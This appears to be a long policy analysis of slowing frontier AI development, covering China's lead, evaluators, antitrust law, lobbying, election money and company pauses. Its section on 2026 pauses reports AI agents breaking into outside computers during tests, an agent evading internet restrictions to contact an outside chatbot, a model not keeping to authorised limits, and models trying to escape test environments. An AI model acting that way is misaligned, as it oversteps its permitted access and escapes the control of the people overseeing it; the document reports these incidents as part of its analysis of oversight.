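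A lead of six to 12 months would therefore last two to six generations. If each generation takes six months to build, not counting the wait, that is between 18 months and four years. The lead would last longer if each wait shortened it by less than the wait's full length, which is likely.

On these assumptions, though, America acting alone could delay development by only six to 12 months in total before its lead ran out, however it spread out the delays. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would require either a longer lead or a slowdown that affects China as well.

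A single company has even less time to spare. Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Calder leads its nearest American rival by three months and only Calder waits, it will lose that lead after one or two generations.

### Whether Chinese laboratories would slow down too

Chinese laboratories learn from published American research and copy American models, so their progress depends partly on American progress, which the table doesn't account for. They copy mainly through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk calls all such borrowing "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides behind the leader to save energy. A laboratory that follows can also buy training data at a lower price a few months after the leader does.

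The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. By its figures, which ChinaTalk cites, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts the lead by about half, to 6.5 months.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power and copying helped China as much as before, the lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. If they gave up three-quarters, it would disappear. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, to eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not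 all of it.

Holding back releases would give up less of the lead than slowing development. Suppose Calder keeps Heron internal until 1 March instead of selling it from 1 September, and continues developing its next model. A Chinese laboratory then can't start training on Heron's answers until March. If training on those answers gains the laboratory about six months, a six-month delay in release may leave the real gap about the same. But this isn't pacing, because Calder's internal models keep getting more capable.

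These estimates rest on little evidence. The Institute for Progress relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, and other estimates vary a good deal. The argument is also weakest for full recursive self-improvement, the case that worries Amodei most, because a laboratory whose model can build a better one without people no longer needs a leader to follow. If a Chinese laboratory built such a model while American ones were waiting, it might pull ahead in weeks.

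### Chips, copying and theft

Amodei has long seen export controls as what allows American companies to be cautious. In February 2025 he wanted the controls to preserve a two-year lead over China, so that companies could use part of that time to work on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He expected neither country to hold back if the two were level. His latest figure for the lead is at most half the two years he wanted.

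Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026), in Senate testimony supporting export controls on chips, said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

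The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both back three bills that legislators want to include in a defence law due before the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, and another would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy. The third would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

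Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had lost Nvidia much of the Chinese market without stopping Chinese AI, and had given Chinese companies and their government a reason to invest in their own chips. He would rather have developers everywhere depend on American technology. Nvidia has also opposed building kill switches into chips, because hackers might learn to use them. It has since accepted that Congress may limit its sales.

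Huang may be right about the long run, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and help it improve. Judging by Feith's figures, this hasn't closed the gap so far. If the dangerous period is the next two years, as Amodei believes, the short-run effect matters more for pacing. Neither company is neutral, since Nvidia would gain from sales to China and Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

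Chip controls do little to stop companies from copying a model by training on its outputs. Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had put about 16 million exchanges through its models to gather training data, and ChinaTalk describes an Alibaba campaign, reported in September, of 151 million exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect such requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. Stopping the copying altogether would probably mean cutting off many legitimate customers.

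Theft would be worse, because if a Chinese laboratory stole Heron's weights, America's lead would shrink to whatever Calder had built since, even if no company had slowed down. The Indian Express reported that in September Amodei asked for stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation. Secure data centres matter more when development slows, because companies then take longer to replace a stolen model with a better one.

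### An agreement with China

A deal that slowed both countries would avoid giving a rival the lead. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek one, but he also wants America to keep its export controls while it negotiates.

The Chinese government's position makes that combination difficult. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and barriers that hold other countries back. China has since proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The state newspaper China Daily was blunter about Amodei's plan, comparing it to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

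China has reason to object to a deal that slows both sides equally, because it would stay behind. America could offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits that it could verify, but that would give up the advantage that Amodei thinks allows American companies to slow down. Anthropic has also argued, in a paper on how the contest might stand in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI, a position unlikely to draw China into negotiations.

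In 2025 Amodei said China had shown little interest in American safety proposals, and that only very convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation would change this. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed these steps in November. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

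*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier models. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

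Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States and China, where the leading laboratories are, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India. The signatories can't stop a training run in California, but they could keep untested models out of their markets. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

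### How an embedded evaluator would check

Any agreement to slow down gives each party a reason to cheat. Suppose Calder has promised that for 60 days it won't use Heron to develop Heron's successor. An outsider who tests only the finished successor can't tell whether Calder used Heron to write the training code. An embedded evaluator could read the records of which model each engineer used, compare them with bills for computing power, and question staff. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

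The number of violations the evaluators would find depends on how many tasks they could examine. Suppose Calder's staff give Heron 2,000 tasks during those 60 days, and 20 of the tasks break the rule. If the evaluators examine 100 tasks at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one task breaks the rule, the chance is 5 per cent. Evaluators are therefore likely to notice widespread violations by a company, but they could easily miss a violation by one engineer, especially if the engineer described the task as safety work.

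Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside a large bank because it knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can legally demand records and order the bank to change, while an AI company invites its evaluators and can stop inviting them. AI evaluators are also supposed to publish their findings, which bank examiners normally keep confidential.

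Banking also shows that access isn't enough. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but according to the Federal Reserve's own review, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Anthropic let in a team of six from METR in October. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions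 without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. They include SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks and needs the company's approval to publish.

The first major result appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. That concern is sensible, since publishing the details could speed up the race that pacing is supposed to slow. But it means outsiders have to take METR's word for much of what it found. This might be enough for a pacing agreement, because OpenAI wouldn't need to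 see Anthropic's secrets if it trusted METR's report that Anthropic was keeping to the limit.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a particular task; for example, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks).

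| | Bank examiners in the US | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Size | Resident teams at the largest banks | Six people | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Main limits | Few | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | An agreed scope for each project, and limits on which staff they can talk to |
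| What they can publish | Usually nothing about a particular bank | Their findings, with redactions | It varies; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Mowshowitz calls the assessors good choices but says they have far less access than employees. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The second gap matters most for pacing, because a promise to slow down would need that kind of check. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also worked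 closely with outside investigators and know what access those investigators need.

Anthropic gives independent researchers better access, but it is still limited. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The companies also choose their evaluators, and Reuters says this has led experts to question the evaluators' independence.

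Evaluators at Anthropic can't show what Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are doing, and none of those laboratories has taken part in Amodei's plan. An international agreement would probably have to begin with things that are harder to hide than an engineer's work, such as large data centres and their chips.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Even if American companies could verify one another's promises, making those promises together might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including ones whose only purpose is to make competitors produce less. A good motive is no defence for these. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the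 harm.

If Calder and its closest rival each promised to hold back their next model until March, a judge could easily see that as an agreement to limit output. They would run less legal risk by developing a better filter together and deciding separately when to release their models. An existing law on joint research protects such projects, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial.

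On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had already made an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to prove an agreement from these statements alone, because supporting an idea does not commit a company to act on it, and nobody specified how much to slow down or when.

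Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an actual agreement between AI companies to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are lawful.

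Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them. David Sacks calls the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. That is probably true of embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them without consulting its rivals.

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to observe the waiting period, Calder and its rivals would be obeying the law, and American companies are generally free to lobby together for such a law. An antitrust exemption for private agreements would be less secure, because it wouldn't bind competition authorities abroad. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.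 AI companies that agree on a common safety standard would therefore be wise to let each member exceed it.

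## Whether companies act as they speak

AI companies can lobby for the rules they praise without breaking antitrust law. Their letters to legislators, political donations and training schedules are better evidence of what they want than their essays, because a company that means what it writes should sometimes accept a rule or a delay that hurts it.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test, in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Besides the duty of reasonable care that Andrew Ng objected to, it would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep a way to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million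 in damage.

SB 1047 would not have required an official to approve a model before its release. If the bill had covered Heron, Calder could have released it on 1 September, but would have risked a lawsuit from the attorney general over a filter that Calder knew was failing. The bill was therefore milder than the licence Altman had requested 15 months earlier.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any. In May 2025, Altman told senators that prior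 approval would be disastrous.

Google and Meta also objected in letters. Meta's main concern was open-weight models.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Anthropic now wants the government to act before harm occurs, which is almost the opposite of what it asked for in 2024. Amodei says the evidence of danger has become much stronger since then, which is a fair reason to change position. Still, when a bill with real penalties had a chance of becoming law, Anthropic helped to weaken it and then gave it lukewarm support.

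Elon Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it "a tough call". The bill would have covered his own company's largest models as well as his rivals'. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

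### Support for narrower laws

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it that September. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta lobbied against the bill but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

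According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the two companies helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers technology policy, told the publication that a federal law based on them would therefore meet less industry resistance. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress does. A company's support for a law it helped shape is weak evidence that it would accept one it disliked. But both companies took part in the negotiations over Illinois's outside audits, which California does not require, so they did not simply push for the lightest law available.

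The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, the most advanced developers agree to assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, though Google warned that it could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Signing added fairly little to the other companies' obligations, because the AI Act binds them either way.

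### Who wants to override the states

The ten-year halt on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025 divided the companies more clearly. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes Amodei's public campaign against the halt as one of several feuds he had that year with the government and the rest of the industry. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were pressing senators to accept the halt.

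Two senators tried to save the halt with a compromise on 30 June. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supported the halt, explains that they cut it to five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this would make the exemption worthless. The deal collapsed, and the Senate removed the halt the next day.

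Musk's companies have been less consistent, or at least more selective, about state laws. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and so did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original law mostly dealt with discrimination in automated decisions, so Musk could oppose it and still want rules against catastrophic risk. His support for SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the cursory safety framework that xAI published under SB 53.

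In September 2026 OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal law requiring outside assessment. The bill would also have overridden the main state laws on frontier models, as OpenAI had wanted since 2025. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan proposed a revision that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Support for the revised bill would show that OpenAI wants the audits for their own sake, whereas withdrawal would suggest that it mainly wanted the override.

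Anthropic's position on state AI laws has changed twice in six months. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Its October draft bill would have overridden some of California's rules, including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas", as thezvi quotes him. The October draft is consistent with the June statement if Anthropic considered the draft a strong law. But the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways, and Anthropic promised to change the part on state laws only after the press had reported it.

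"Silent" in the table means that the company took no clear public position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| SB 53 (2025) | Sought changes | Supported | Silent | Opposed, then welcomed | Silent |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Sought changes, then supported | Silent | Silent | Silent |
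| EU code of practice (2025) | Supported | Supported | Supported, with reservations | Opposed | Supported the safety chapter only |
| Halt on state AI laws (2025) | Sought a federal law overriding states | Opposed | Supported, reportedly | Supported, reportedly | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supported parts | Offered its own draft | Silent | Silent | Silent |

OpenAI has become more willing to support legislation, but the laws it supports require less than SB 1047 would have. Of the five companies, Anthropic has the most favourable record on safety laws, although it usually asked for lighter terms first. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A company can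 therefore lobby about its own costs as well as about safety.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state ones, and Public First wants stricter oversight. Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to Bloomberg's count, reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

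Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic as a company. The best-known money on the other side came from individuals, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rather than from OpenAI itself.

| Donor | Whose money | Reported amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
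| Anthropic | The company's | About $40 million | Public First Action |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their own | $12.5 million each in 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | The company's | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| Meta | The company's | Tens of millions of dollars promised in 2025 | Its own groups for state elections |

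The figures for Andreessen, Horowitz and Perplexity come from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). These figures are incomplete, partly because Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. NDTV Profit also lists Amodei personally among Public First's funders, but gives no amount.

Some of the same people gave much more to ordinary party politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put the Brockmans' total at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns, and Andreessen and Horowitz's at $116 million. Musk spent over $445 million, about half of it supporting Republicans in Texas. Not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI policy, since these donors all have other reasons to favour a party.

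The best test of OpenAI's words was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost in June. OpenAI had welcomed the final version of the act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future. Brockman used his own money, so this does not prove that OpenAI wanted Bores to lose. But legislators deciding whether to write the next AI law may not care whether the money was Brockman's or OpenAI's.

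After the race, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. This is one of the few cases where internal pressure visibly changed what a company leader did about regulation.

Anthropic's gifts fit its public position better, since Public First supported Bores and gave $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener won a seat in Congress. The gifts were also useful to Anthropic, because a legislator who owes his seat partly to its money may listen to its views on a bill's details.

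The results are weaker evidence of this money's influence than either side claims. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS cites. Leading the Future's network did take a risk in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator who lost.

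Candidates also don't always do what their donors hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that the group also supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary. The next month, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state laws with a national one, as the group says it wants, but also contains an emergency power to stop a model.

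### The promise Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once had the clearest promise of any AI company to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model might offer advice on making a biological weapon, but the advice would be unreliable or no better than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make one. Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic would pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were in place.

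The policy had some effect. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch for further tests, without knowing how they would turn out. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision to delay painful, because rivals were launching models and he was completing a funding round.

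Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had dropped this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. But in the 2023 version Anthropic had also promised detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching level 4, and the current policy left those out.

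In February 2026, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause. Under the old rule, as Semafor describes it, Anthropic would stop training once a model crossed a threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

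Suppose Calder finds that Heron's successor could help a novice make a virus, and that Calder's data centre is too easy to break into. Under the old rule, Calder has to stop training even if a rival is a week behind. The new rule lets it continue because the rival is so close. The promise to stop is therefore weakest when competitors are closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

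Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If Calder stops and its rival does not, the rival may release the dangerous model a week later with worse safeguards. Openly dropping a promise is also better than leaving it in place while intending to break it. But Anthropic must have known in 2023 that competitors might not stop. The policy was valuable because it was meant to hold in that situation, and outsiders who relied on it learned that Anthropic could remove it when it became burdensome.

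### What stopped in 2026

Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some work, though no law required it. Several of these decisions came after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

| What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos | February to June | Internal use, and access for selected partners from April | Anthropic |
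| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in summer; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers on 3 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Sales and other training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's remaining training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | From September, with no end date announced | Sales of existing products | OpenAI |
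| The October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | New releases and other research | No outside check announced |
| Use of a new Anthropic model to make future ones more capable | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Safety research and sales | No outside check announced |

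OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It began after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. About a week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what testers had authorised. That decision is better evidence of restraint than a short break in training, because OpenAI held back a product that was nearly ready to sell. It also suggests that bad enough results in internal tests can change the company's launch plans.

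The companies also changed their routines. Anthropic built a system that stops a task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape its test environment, according to Fortune (2026). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Moving the engineers meant giving up some product work, though Anthropic also needs good security to protect its own secrets.

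Google has not announced a comparable pause in training. Meta says it delayed its Muse model for several months but has given outsiders little information to judge that claim.

### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. He said no particular incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

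Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which said the company had "recently" put off pretraining a model for more than a month to protect it from theft. The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, but when the public heard about it five weeks later, it was presented as an act of leadership. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start then.

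How much a six-week delay slows progress depends on what the company does with its chips in the meantime. Suppose Calder puts off pretraining Heron's successor from mid-November to January. It loses six weeks if its chips stand idle, but if it uses them to give Heron more reinforcement learning, Heron keeps improving and the successor may benefit from what Calder learns. In Anthropic's case, new products kept coming out, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though the company is holding back some newer models from general release until it has better filters.

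In the earlier example, a 60-day wait made Calder's next model take 17 per cent longer. A 14-day wait would add only about 4 per cent. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it may be useful as one, because Anthropic can find out how hard it is to separate safety research from capability research before Congress tries to put the distinction into law.

Outsiders could audit Anthropic's calendar to some extent, although Tech Trenches argues that none could. Its post reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Evaluators with similar access could compare the plans for the training run with the computing records, and sample the tasks that staff give a new model during the 14 days. Anthropic has not said that it has asked anyone to do either. Asking would take the company little effort, and a refusal to do so would be informative.

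### The accord at the White House

On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework together and have third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors wanted this immediately, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

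On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a milder agreement, a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and press reports of its terms mention no limit on the pace of development. An opinion article in Common Dreams dismissed such self-regulation as "tantamount today to no regulation".

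Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their leaders had rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, which suggests that they did not expect the accord to slow them down. It could still matter if an auditor found that a company had ignored its own controls, because the company would then have broken a public promise to the president. Antitrust law gave the laboratories some reason to avoid the stronger agreement the state legislators wanted, but it did not stop any of them from promising to slow down alone.

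### What Anthropic owes its investors and suppliers

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

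The business depends on frequent launches. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research, but it has said that safety received 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July. That is a small share for a company that wants safety to catch up, although some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

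Anthropic has also promised to buy a large amount of computing power, but it left the total out of its public prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two estimates. Reuters, which saw the confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic must pay even if it does not use the computers. MarketWatch later counted up to $807 billion, but this includes spending that may never happen.

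Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under its agreements with SpaceX's AI division once all the computing capacity is ready in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. A delay in pretraining would not waste all of that money, because Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers. A halt that also stopped new products would be much more expensive, because Anthropic would keep paying while rivals took its customers.

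Common Dreams concludes that these contracts and Anthropic's new shareholders create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that Anthropic's own safety researchers recommend. It calls on Congress to let regulators pause training regardless of any computing contract. That would make a pause lawful but leave open who pays for the unused computers, so companies would still have a strong reason to fight one.

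Despite this incentive, Anthropic could afford a pause of several months if its leaders thought one necessary. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If 80 per cent of the $518 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $41 billion a year, and the cash alone would cover roughly three years. The founders also control the company through a special share, so ordinary shareholders cannot easily remove Amodei for slowing down. In the prospectus, though, Anthropic told investors that apart from admitting evaluators, it would pace development only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait goes slightly beyond that, and so does the six-week delay if Anthropic made it to slow down and not just to improve security.

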